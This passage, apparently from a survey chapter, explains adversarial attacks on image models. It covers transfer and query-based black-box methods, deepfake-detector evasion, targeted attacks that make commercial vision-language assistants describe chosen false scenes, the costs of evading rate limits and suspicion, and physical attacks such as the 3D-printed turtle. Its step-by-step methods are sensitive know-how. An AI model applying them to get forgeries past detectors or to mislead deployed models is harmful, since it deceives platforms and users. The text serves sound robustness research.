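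Attacks with an advanced objective try to disturb the surrogate's intermediate layers, because different models are more alike in their intermediate features than in their final outputs. Model-related attacks change the surrogate itself, either by altering how the gradient flows back through it or by training it further. Generation-based attacks train a second network on many images so that it can produce a perturbation for a new image without a search.

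An attacker can combine methods from several families, so the ranking of families matters less than the size of the improvement. Many of the strongest methods compute dozens of gradients for each one the plain attack computes, but this requires only extra time on the attacker's own computer. Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods did worse than older ones that had been left out of the original comparisons. The untargeted success rates include any images that the victim model would have misclassified anyway.

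### When the attacker needs a particular error

Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong class, still transfer much less often. The benchmark allows them 300 steps instead of 10. The table shows how often each model gave the chosen class.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 54.2% | 21.6% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 23.0% |
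| OPS | 84.4% | 19.7% | 13.0% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% |

The Logit attack raises the chosen class's score directly, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the surrogate becomes confident. It failed on more than 40% of images even on the surrogate, so not all of its failures on other models are due to poor transfer. CFM mixes features of unrelated, unaltered images into the surrogate's internal layers during the attack, which keeps the perturbation from relying on one exact pattern of features. Everywhere divides the image into small regions and tries to make every region suggest the chosen class, since the attacker doesn't know which regions the victim model will rely on.

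Wang and colleagues name Everywhere as the state of the art among targeted input transformations, which is true only of methods designed to be targeted. L2T, an untargeted method that they adapted for targeted attacks, beat it on all seven undefended victim models. L2T learns at each step which combination of transformations helps most.

OPS was the most successful attack when any wrong class counted. On ViT, it produced a wrong class for 90.6% of images but the chosen class for only 13.0%. The basic ensemble attack of Liu and colleagues never produced the chosen class on ViT. An untargeted success rate is therefore very weak evidence of how often an attacker can get one particular label.

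### Which surrogate?

Most of the benchmark's attacks start from ResNet-50, so it can't show how much the choice of surrogate matters. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) varied the surrogate in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors to judge whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated, one for each combination of six backbones (main networks, such as ResNet34), two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated pictures.

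For each detector, the researchers then altered 2,000 manipulated pictures, with ε = 8/255, so that the detector would classify them as authentic, and tested the results on the other 59. This goal is realistic because someone spreading a deepfake needs that particular picture to pass and can alter it freely as long as it still looks convincing. The researchers used two attacks, a version of AutoAttack and a Carlini-Wagner attack averaged over small random rotations, shifts, size changes and noise.

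The next table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the surrogate and the victim model shared one property, with the other measured properties held equal.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

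The effect of pretraining may be the most useful to an attacker. Developers often start from a public pretrained model and train it further for their own task, and an attacker can download the same model. The later training evidently doesn't remove the weaknesses a detector inherits. However, the property that matters most differs between the two attacks, so there is no fixed rule for choosing a surrogate. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

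Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they were built on. On the others, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and the Carlini-Wagner attack 19.52%. These averages make the detectors look safer than they are. Suppose ten surrogates each produce a version of every picture, and each surrogate's versions fool the victim model on 10% of the pictures. The average success rate is 10% whether the surrogates all succeed on the same pictures or each succeeds on a different tenth. But some version of every picture gets through in the second case, compared with only 10% of the pictures in the first.

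To tell these cases apart, Mamede and colleagues counted a picture as vulnerable if any of its altered versions fooled the victim model. With all 59 other detectors as surrogates, 96.37% of pictures were vulnerable on average. When they excluded every surrogate that had the victim model's backbone or whose training data included all of the victim's manipulated pictures, the average was still 64.48%.

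That second figure is an upper limit for an attacker with those surrogates, because it assumes he always submits the right version. Depending on the victim model, 30 or 40 surrogates remain, which give 60 or 80 versions of each picture. The attacker could reach the limit if he can upload them all and see which ones stay online. If he has only one attempt, he should expect a result closer to the average, or somewhat better if he guesses the pretraining correctly.

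A forger might not need an attack at all. On a mixture of manipulation types, the detectors gave a random fake a higher score than a random real picture only about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on a single type did so about 93% of the time on that type. A forger could therefore make a fake much harder to detect by using a technique that the detector hadn't seen.

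### Commercial models that describe pictures

Large vision-language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer questions about pictures. The companies behind these three products keep their models' parameters private, but an attacker can use public image encoders as surrogates. An encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture shows. CLIP, a widely used family of encoders, learned to do this by matching pictures with captions.

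Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three CLIP encoders. Their method, M-Attack, starts with two pictures: the one to alter and a target picture that shows what the victim model should describe. Each of its 300 steps goes as follows:

1. Crop both pictures at random, keeping between half and all of each, and enlarge the crops to full size.
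2. Compute the crops' embeddings with each encoder.
3. Change the first picture so that the embeddings become more similar, without moving any pixel by more than 16 of 255 levels.

The cropping is essential. When the researchers matched whole pictures instead, the embeddings became more similar than with any other variant. But the attack transferred worst because it had overfitted the encoders, much as the plain iterative attack overfits ResNet-50. Earlier attacks of this kind had often failed by making the victim model describe the picture as "blurry" or "abstract".

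A language model scores each attack by comparing the victim model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture, and a similarity above 0.3 counts as a success. By this measure, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of pictures against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5.

The threshold is lenient, so Li and colleagues also listed keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked how many appeared in the description. GPT-4o's description contained all the keywords for only 13% of pictures. Meeting the threshold is enough for an attacker who wants the model to report some other scene, but one who needs a specific false statement needs something closer to a full keyword match.

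Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, improved M-Attack and tested it on newer models. They noticed that two crops of the same picture gave gradients almost at right angles, even when the crops largely overlapped, so successive steps partly undid each other. Their version averages the gradient over ten crops per step, adds two more pictures similar to the target, uses momentum and chooses a more varied set of four encoders.

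| Victim model | M-Attack | Improved version | Improved version, all keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 35% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 47% |

Adding two more surrogates, neither a CLIP encoder, raised the improved version's success rate to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Weak attacks in the same test succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time, so chance similarities explain few of these successes.

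The exact percentages are uncertain. They come from 100 pairs of pictures, and other experiments in the paper that list the same settings give 68% and 69% for GPT-6 Astra and 58% and 72% for GPT-6 Luna. On 1,000 pairs, the improved version succeeded 53% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 61% against GPT-6 Luna, still well above the older attacks.

Newer models aren't always harder to fool. M-Attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell from 95% with GPT-4o to 40% with GPT-6 Astra, but on Anthropic's it rose from 29% with Claude 3.5 to 85% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two studies used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such large changes. Outsiders can only guess at the reason because they don't know how the companies built and trained their image encoders.

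The success rate depends heavily on the perturbation budget. In one comparison on GPT-6 Astra, it fell from 68% with a budget of 16 levels to 44% with 8 and 13% with 4. Larger changes are also easier to see. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to look for altered pictures, the participants spotted 42% of those with a budget of 16 and 27% of those with a budget of 8. A user who wasn't looking for them would presumably notice fewer.

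Extra reasoning doesn't seem to protect the model under attack much. The improved attack succeeded on 98% of pictures with o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. In one example, o3 flagged the centre of the picture as uncertain and enlarged it, but still gave an answer close to the target picture.

An attack can also change only part of what a model says about a picture. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) includes examples in which GPT-4 gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer to one question about a picture but answered an unrelated question correctly. Such an error would be harder for a user to notice because the rest of what the model says about the picture is right.

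Published successes don't always carry over to later models. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that GPT-4o described an altered picture of a monkey as a baseball player preparing to pitch. When Zhao and colleagues ran this attack on the six models in the table, it succeeded on 1% to 4% of pictures. Their test may understate how well the attack works, because some of the images the attack relies on were unavailable and they had to use a substitute.

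### From one task to another

When Yuan and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no attack that achieved the hardest of their three levels of transfer, between models trained for different tasks. Attacks built on CLIP have since achieved it against commercial models. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, whereas the commercial models write descriptions and answer questions. The attacker can even choose roughly what those models describe.

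An attack built on CLIP may transfer to a vision-language model because that model also has to encode the picture before it can write about it. If its encoder learned from similar data in a similar way to CLIP, the attack only has to transfer between the two encoders, since the language model describes whatever its encoder passes on. However, *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) suggests that many encoder-based attacks do poorly on vision-language models because they mainly disturb the encoder's overall summary of the picture, while these models also use details from individual patches.

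Attacks transfer unevenly to models trained on other kinds of picture. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trained a perturbation generator against four ImageNet classifiers and tested it on classifiers trained on other datasets, changing each pixel value by at most 10 levels. The attack reduced a bird-species classifier to 29% accuracy, but a house-number classifier was still 86% accurate. ImageNet contains many birds, so a bird classifier probably relies on features that ImageNet models also use, while a model that reads digits has less in common with them.

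## How does an attacker work from the model's answers alone?

An attacker who can query the victim model can submit an altered input, see how the answer changes, and use that to choose the next alteration. Such a query attack needs no surrogate model, so it doesn't rely on transfer, and it can correct a perturbation that narrowly fails. The number of queries ranges from one to several million per picture, depending mostly on how much each answer reveals and on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong class.

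### When the model returns every score

An attacker who sees the probabilities can measure the gradient instead of computing it from the parameters. The first pixel of the three-pixel cat is 0.2. The loss is 0.501 if he raises it to 0.21 and 0.525 if he lowers it to 0.19. The slope is therefore about (0.501 − 0.525) / 0.02 = −1.2, which matches the exact value. Each pixel takes two queries, so he needs six to measure the whole gradient.

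Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, applied this method, known as finite differences, to large networks:

slope for value i ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is the attacker's loss, eᵢ is a change to value i alone, and h is the size of the change, 0.0001 in their experiments. The formula takes few queries for three pixels but many for a photograph. Inception v3 takes colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 values, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries, two for each value. If each query takes 20 milliseconds, a single step takes about three hours, and an iterated attack may need hundreds of steps.

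ZOO reduces the number of queries in two main ways. It measures the slopes for 128 values at a time and changes those values without waiting for the full gradient. It also searches for a coarse noise image of 32 by 32 pixels, with only 3,072 values, and enlarges it to cover the photograph. ZOO uses the same objective as the Carlini-Wagner attack, but with the logarithms of the probabilities in place of the scores before softmax, which the attacker can't see.

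ZOO made Inception v3 misclassify 88.9% of 150 photographs, using at most 384,000 queries per photograph, fewer than it would take to estimate one full gradient. The changes were about three times as large as those of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. Reaching a chosen class was much harder. Chen, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it on one photograph, trying to get a bagel classified as a grand piano. They had to switch to finer noise images partway through, and the label first changed after about 3.9 million queries. Even then, "grand piano" was the top class with a probability of just over 0.6%, because the remaining probability was spread over the other 999 classes.

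Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, made targeted attacks far cheaper by changing every pixel at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient from random noise patterns:

g ≈ (1 / 2mσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

F is the probability of the chosen class, each uᵢ is a pattern with a random number for every pixel value, σ sets the strength of the noise, and m is the number of patterns. A pattern gets a positive weight in the sum if adding it gives a higher probability than subtracting it, and a negative weight if adding it gives a lower one.

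Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues made each estimate from 50 noisy copies of the picture, produced by adding and subtracting 25 noise patterns. This takes about one ten-thousandth of the queries that the pixel-by-pixel method needs, but the estimate is rough. With 25 patterns in 268,203 dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about √(25/268,203), or 0.01.

A rough estimate is still enough to make progress. As long as the noise is faint enough for the model to behave linearly, no term in the sum points away from the true gradient, because a pattern that does gets a negative weight, which reverses it. The errors in successive estimates are unrelated, so over many steps they partly cancel while the small correct part adds up.

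The attacker then runs PGD with these estimates in place of real gradients. The attack succeeded on Inception v3 for 99.2% of 1,000 pictures, with ε = 0.05 and a random target class for each picture. The median number of queries was 11,550, enough for about 230 gradient estimates.

### Random search

An attacker can also do without a gradient altogether. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the method that AutoAttack later included to catch models with masked gradients. In its L∞ version it works like this:

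1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each stripe's red, green and blue values by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position, and choose at random whether to raise or lower each colour within it by ε from the original.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

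The first squares cover 5% of the picture, which is 67 by 67 pixels for Inception v3. The attack always changes every pixel by the full amount the budget allows, unless that would make the pixel darker than black or lighter than white, so the search only has to find the direction of each change.

Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per picture and counted any wrong class as a success.

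| Victim model | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 means the random stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the pictures, before the attack had used any of the model's answers. The shape of the later changes matters too. Scattering the same number of changed pixels at random, instead of grouping them in a square, raised the average on ResNet-50 from 73 queries to 339. Convolutional networks process small blocks of neighbouring pixels, and a square completely fills more of these blocks than any other shape of the same area.

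On one adversarially trained MNIST model with masked gradients, PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0% at an L2 budget of 2.5, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

### When the model returns only its top scores

Many commercial services return scores for only a few classes. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in their review *SoK* that this makes little difference to an attacker who can use any wrong answer, because the correct class stays at the top of the list, with its score visible, until the attack succeeds.

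Suppose an attacker wants a model to label a picture of a bagel "grand piano". If the model returns only its top five classes, "grand piano" won't be among them, so the attacker can't tell whether a change has made it more likely. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues start instead with a picture of a piano. They alternate between moving it closer to the picture of the bagel while "grand piano" stays among the returned classes, and using NES to raise the probability of "grand piano" again. When the model returned only the top class and its probability, this attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries.

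They also tried it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of labels with scores. The scores weren't probabilities, and Google didn't publish the full set of labels. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The limit on the change was ε = 0.1, about 26 of 255 brightness levels. They report this result for only one picture.

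### When the model returns only a label

An attacker can't tell from a single label how close the model is to changing its answer. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues estimated this by making 50 slightly noisy copies of a picture and counting how many received the chosen label. They used this count in place of the probability, but each gradient estimate then took 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

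Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had a simpler idea, which they call the Boundary Attack. It starts from an input that already has a label the attacker wants, however different it looks, and moves towards the original without losing that label. For a targeted attack, the starting point is any picture of the chosen class. For an untargeted one, it can be random noise. Each round has three steps:

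1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original.
2. If the label is still one the attacker wants, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new picture if the label survives this step too, and otherwise go back.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Over a short enough distance, the boundary between two classes is almost flat, so about half of all random sideways steps should land where the model still gives the wrong output. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them. The steps towards the original input also have to become shorter as the attack gets close to it, and the attack ends when their length approaches zero.

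With enough queries, the method performs about as well as white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its untargeted perturbations were typically smaller than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack at default settings and only slightly larger than DeepFool's. Brendel and colleagues also applied it to two commercial Clarifai models, which recognised brands and celebrities. The method works with any criterion for success that the attacker can check, such as the number of wrong words in a speech transcript.

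This kind of attack starts with an image that already has the wanted label. If the attacker runs out of queries, the image still looks too much like the dog to pass for the skiers. A success rate therefore means little here unless it comes with a limit on the size of the change.

HopSkipJump, introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), replaces most of the random walk with moves in an estimated direction. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes the attack's main steps. The attacker first finds the boundary by binary search between the original and a picture with the wanted label. Each query tests the midpoint of the remaining interval and halves it, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance.

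At the boundary, even a label is informative, because a tiny change can flip it. The attacker tries many small random changes, adds up those that keep the wanted label and subtracts those that lose it. The total points roughly perpendicular to the boundary, toward the side with the wanted label, much as the NES estimate points along the gradient. The attacker takes a step in that direction, moves back toward the original input until he finds the boundary again, and repeats.

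HopSkipJump needed far fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks, but a few hundred aren't enough to avoid easily visible changes. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) tested HopSkipJump's L∞ version on ResNet-50 with 500 queries per photograph. The changes had an average L∞ size of 0.361, more than a third of the brightness range.

Later attacks reduce the number of queries further. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing both at the same distance from the original. If only one changes the label, that direction is better. The attacker doesn't have to measure exactly where either direction crosses the boundary. On six ImageNet models, ADBA outperformed four earlier label-only attacks.

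### Combining a surrogate with queries

Many attackers can both download a surrogate and query the victim model. Suya and colleagues describe two ways to combine them. The attacker can use the surrogate to find a good starting point for the queries or to choose which directions to try. The attacker can also use the victim's answers to retrain the surrogate or to work out which of several surrogates to rely on most.

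The simplest hybrid can be very effective. Suya and colleagues built adversarial examples on four surrogates, submitted them to the victim model, and ran Square Attack only on the pictures that failed to fool it. They compared this with plain Square Attack and with ODS-RGF, an earlier hybrid that uses the surrogates to choose its search directions. The comparison used the test setup from the ODS-RGF paper.

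| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogates, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

An average of 117 queries could come from very uneven results, for example if the attack succeeded on the first query for 95% of the pictures and took the usual 2,317 for the other 5%. An attacker who can choose among many pictures would then almost never need a long search, but one who must use a particular picture might.

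Other hybrids search a small space that the surrogates define. BASES assigns each surrogate a weight, computes an adversarial example against the weighted group, and adjusts the weights according to the victim's answers. With ten surrogates, it adjusts ten weights instead of the image's 268,203 pixel values. TREMBA uses the surrogates to train a network that turns a short list of numbers into a perturbation, then queries the victim to search for numbers that work.

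These shortcuts only help if the surrogates resemble the victim. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested both methods on 5,000 photographs with a budget of 4/255. Against an undefended ResNet-50, BASES succeeded 81% of the time and TREMBA 90%. Against a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, they succeeded 3% and 4% of the time, while Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, succeeded 16% of the time. Giving BASES and TREMBA four times as many queries didn't close the gap.

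The surrogates in that test were undefended, so they probably directed the search toward weaknesses that the defended model no longer had. When Djilani and colleagues added robust surrogates to BASES, its success rate against another well-defended model rose from 1.3% to 12.6%.

### What 164 attacks assume

Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, published up to 2023, and sorted them by what the attacker has to work with. They use four dimensions:

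- Whether the attacker can query the victim model before submitting the final input.
- What each answer contains: a label, the top few scores or all the scores.
- How closely the attacker's own data resembles the victim's training data.
- Whether there is enough of that data to train a useful model.

Many real attackers probably have plenty of data that only partly resembles the victim's, since anyone can collect pictures from the internet but few outsiders can obtain a company's private training set. The review found no attack designed for this situation. Many commercial services return a model's top few scores, but the review found only one attack designed for that case, the method of Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues.

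Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a model that returns only its top class and that class's score, to test whether existing methods would work in that setting. Each attack had up to 100,000 queries to make the model output a chosen class. The adapted attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew, but for most query counts it did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label.

An attacker can always ignore the score, so the result reflects badly designed attacks and doesn't mean the score is useless. Scores help a lot when the attacker sees all of them. At 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while the best attacks that used every score succeeded almost always. A company that tests its service only with methods designed for top scores could easily overestimate its security.

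Suya and colleagues also object to how researchers compare attacks. Papers on transfer usually give each attack the same number of steps, often 10 or 40, although a step of one method can take many times as long as a step of another. Attackers care about how often they succeed in the time they have, so they have no reason to stop at 40 steps if more would help.

Attacks can rank differently when they get equal time instead of equal numbers of steps. Over 100 steps, the transfer attack SMI-FGSM looked slightly better than another, MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM runs nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes for each batch of five images. Its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% once it had run for long enough.

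Suya and colleagues recommend reporting a query attack's running time alongside its number of queries. They compared two label-only attacks on Inception v3, BayesOpt and RayS. BayesOpt chooses each query using a statistical model of the victim's answers, and it succeeded more often than RayS when queries were scarce. But RayS, which needs little computation to choose a query, succeeded more often when both attacks had the same amount of time.

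The case for measuring attacks by running time seems strongest for transfer attacks, where computation is almost the only resource the attacker needs. It's weaker for query attacks, because an attacker can rent a faster computer but can't make the model's owner accept more queries. Running times also depend on the hardware, so they are harder to compare between papers than step counts.

### Can a query attack guarantee success?

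None of the attacks so far comes with a guarantee that it will fool a particular model. Chistyakova and Pautov argue in their paper of March 2026 that theirs does, under certain assumptions. It alternates between training a surrogate and attacking it:

1. Have the victim model label 300 pictures: the original and those closest to it in a random sample.
2. Train a surrogate on these labels.
3. Find an adversarial example for the surrogate and submit it to the victim.
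4. If the victim gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, stop.
5. Otherwise, add the failed attempt and the victim's label to the training set, restrict the next search to a smaller region around that attempt, and return to step 2.

In the experiments, the distance between successive attempts has to shrink by at least 1% each time. The proof depends on what happens when that distance is very small.

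Suppose the surrogate gives every picture in its training set the same label as the victim, with a margin of at least m, and its outputs can't change faster than a rate γ. The surrogate must then give a training picture and any picture less than m/γ away the same label. The previous attempt is in the training set, so if the latest attempt is that close to it, both get the same label from the surrogate. That label is wrong, because the surrogate mislabels the latest attempt. The victim gives the previous attempt the same wrong label, so the attack has already found an adversarial example.

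If the first search has radius r and each distance is at most t times the one before, this must happen by the time that

r · tⁿ⁻¹ < m/γ

where n is the number of rounds. With r = 0.125 and t = 0.99, as in the experiments, and assuming m/γ = 0.01, it takes 253 rounds.

The argument is sound, but it depends on the assumption that in every round the shrinking region contains an adversarial example for the surrogate and the attacker finds it. This assumption eventually fails if the victim model is robust, meaning that it gives the correct label everywhere within the original radius. The surrogate would learn the correct label for each failed attempt and would have to give the same label to everything very close by, until nothing left in the region fooled it. The lemma therefore applies only to models that have an adversarial example within the original radius, and nobody can know beforehand whether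 a given model does.

Chistyakova and Pautov say the attacker can check in practice whether the surrogate fits its data and whether the search keeps succeeding, and they leave relaxing the second requirement to future work. They hope such methods will help regulators show that a model isn't robust. Any adversarial example already proves that, however the tester found it, but the lemma adds a limit on how long the search can take.

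The experiments don't really test the guarantee. They allow 500 queries and use 300 of them for the first training set. That leaves at most 200 rounds, which shrink the region only to about 13% of its starting radius. The guarantee would cover such a short run only if m/γ were at least about 0.017.

The method did find smaller changes than the other label-only attacks. On 100 photographs, with ResNet-50 as the victim, its average L∞ change was 0.153, compared with 0.180 for the best of the others. All the attacks succeeded on every photograph because they had no fixed limit on the size of the change. The 0.153 average is larger than the stated search radius of 0.125, so either the search went outside that radius or the two figures use different scales. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, 0.153 equals 39 of 255 brightness levels, more than twice the usual limit in transfer experiments.

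### Price, rate limits and suspicion

Outside the laboratory, a service that answers an attacker's queries may charge for them or limit their number. In 2018, according to Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. The table applies this price to the attacks on Inception v3, leaving out the free queries, and shows how long each attack would take if a service allowed 1,000 queries a day.

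| Attack | Answer | Goal | Queries per picture | Cost | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong class | 197 (average) | $0.47 | Less than a day |
| ZOO | All scores | Any wrong class | Up to 384,000 | $922 | About a year |
| NES | All scores | Chosen class | 11,550 (median) | $28 | 12 days |
| NES | Top score | Chosen class | 49,624 (median) | $119 | 50 days |
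| NES | Label | Chosen class | 2.7 million (median) | $6,480 | 7.4 years |
| ZOO | All scores | Chosen class | 3.9 million (one picture) | $9,400 | 10.7 years |

The comparison is only rough because these attacks use different measures for the size of the change, but the most expensive attack costs about 20,000 times as much as the cheapest. For most of them, a daily limit seems a bigger obstacle than the price. A forger might pay $28 to get a valuable fake past a detector, but a picture that takes 12 days to prepare is useless for tomorrow's news. He would also have to pay and wait again for the next picture, because the search starts over.

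An attacker's risk of being noticed depends on how failed queries appear to the service. About half of the Boundary Attack's sideways steps land on the wrong side of the boundary. If the attacker is trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter, the filter blocks each of those uploads. A platform that suspends an account after five blocked uploads would therefore stop the attack after about ten steps. A service can also watch for long series of nearly identical inputs.

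Some attackers face none of these limits. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own computer inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the parameters. The attacker can query it as often as his computing time allows, and nobody else sees the failed attempts. A malware author, by contrast, may be unable to query the detector that will scan his program on somebody else's network, which leaves transfer as the only option.

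## Do these inputs still work in the physical world?

Adversarial examples can survive printing, photography and changes of viewpoint, but usually only if the attacker plans for them and makes a larger change. An attacker who alters a road sign controls only the sign, while the car's camera and software produce the numbers the model receives. Such attacks often succeed in laboratories and simulators, but most failed in the broadest test on commercial cars.

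### From a file to a photograph

Every step between the attacker's computed values and the model can spoil the perturbation. Rounding and compression can affect any file. In the physical world, printers also get colours slightly wrong, the light varies, and the camera adds noise. Motion blurs the picture and changes the angle from one frame to the next.

Distance removes detail too. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 76 cm wide is about 250 pixels wide at 3 metres and 63 at 12 metres. Each pixel at 12 metres covers as much of the sign as 16 pixels at 3 metres, so fine patterns blur into their average colour.

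Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran the first systematic test. They attacked Inception v3 with full access to the model, printed the altered pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, held roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light. Software then cropped and straightened each picture. They took no steps to make the perturbations survive printing and photography.

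The table shows their results for 102 randomly chosen pictures per attack, with a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255. The last column shows what they call the destruction rate, which is the share of successful attacks that failed once the pictures were printed and photographed. An attack counts as successful if the model classified the picture correctly before it and wrongly after it, and as failed if the model then classified the photographed print correctly.

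| Attack | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Iterated, any wrong class | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The model got 71% to 80% of the unaltered pictures right when they were photographed, so all three attacks still lowered its accuracy somewhat. But the attack that worked best on files worked worst on photographs. The extra steps had probably overfitted the perturbation to exact pixel values, similar to the overfitting seen in transfer between models.

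When Kurakin and colleagues kept only pictures that the model misclassified with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate for the iterated attacks rose to 60.0% for the second attack and 87.5% for the third. In separate tests on image files, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the perturbations, but blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of those made by iterated attacks.

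*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that plain attacks did worse, with printing destroying the perturbations from both FGSM and PGD. When the researchers instead computed the loss from the model's predictions on the physical pictures, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, with perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 levels. Small changes can therefore survive a printer and a camera pointed straight at the page, but it is harder to make them work when the camera moves around an object.

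### Averaging over many conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard solution, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker simulates many viewing conditions and looks for one altered input that does well on average across them:

maximise E[log p(t | r(x′)) − λ · d(r(x′), r(x))]

Here r is one set of conditions, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, and r(x′) is the altered input as the camera would see it under those conditions. E is the average over conditions drawn at random from ranges the attacker chooses. The first term is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the chosen class t. The second term is the visible difference d between the altered and original inputs under the same conditions, weighted by λ.

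The logarithm heavily penalises a perturbation for conditions in which it fails. Suppose one perturbation gives the chosen class a probability of 0.5 in each of two conditions, and another gives it 0.95 in one and 0.05 in the other. Both average 0.5, but the average logarithm is −0.69 for the first and −1.52 for the second, so the first scores higher in the search.

At each step, the attacker draws a few random conditions, averages the gradients under those conditions and changes the input a little. Attackers later used the same averaging to defeat defences based on randomness.

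A perturbation has to be larger to keep working when conditions change, as the three-pixel cat shows. Moving each pixel by 0.07 put "dog" ahead by 0.02, but if stronger light then raises every pixel by 0.05, "cat" leads again by 0.08. Moving each pixel by 0.09 instead puts "dog" ahead by 0.14, and it still leads by 0.04 in the stronger light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues also report that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation.

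They applied the method to solid objects by treating the rendering of a 3D model as part of r. For a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface pattern, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the pattern. The simulated conditions included any rotation, a small range of distances, lighting from half to double strength, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours.

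They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle, the randomly chosen target, in 82 photographs, as something else wrong in 16 and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs, as another wrong class in 31 and as a baseball in 10. The model classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

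When the classifier didn't label the turtle "rifle", the next most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster". An attacker who needs one exact label would count these as failures, but one who wants a security camera to report a weapon might not.

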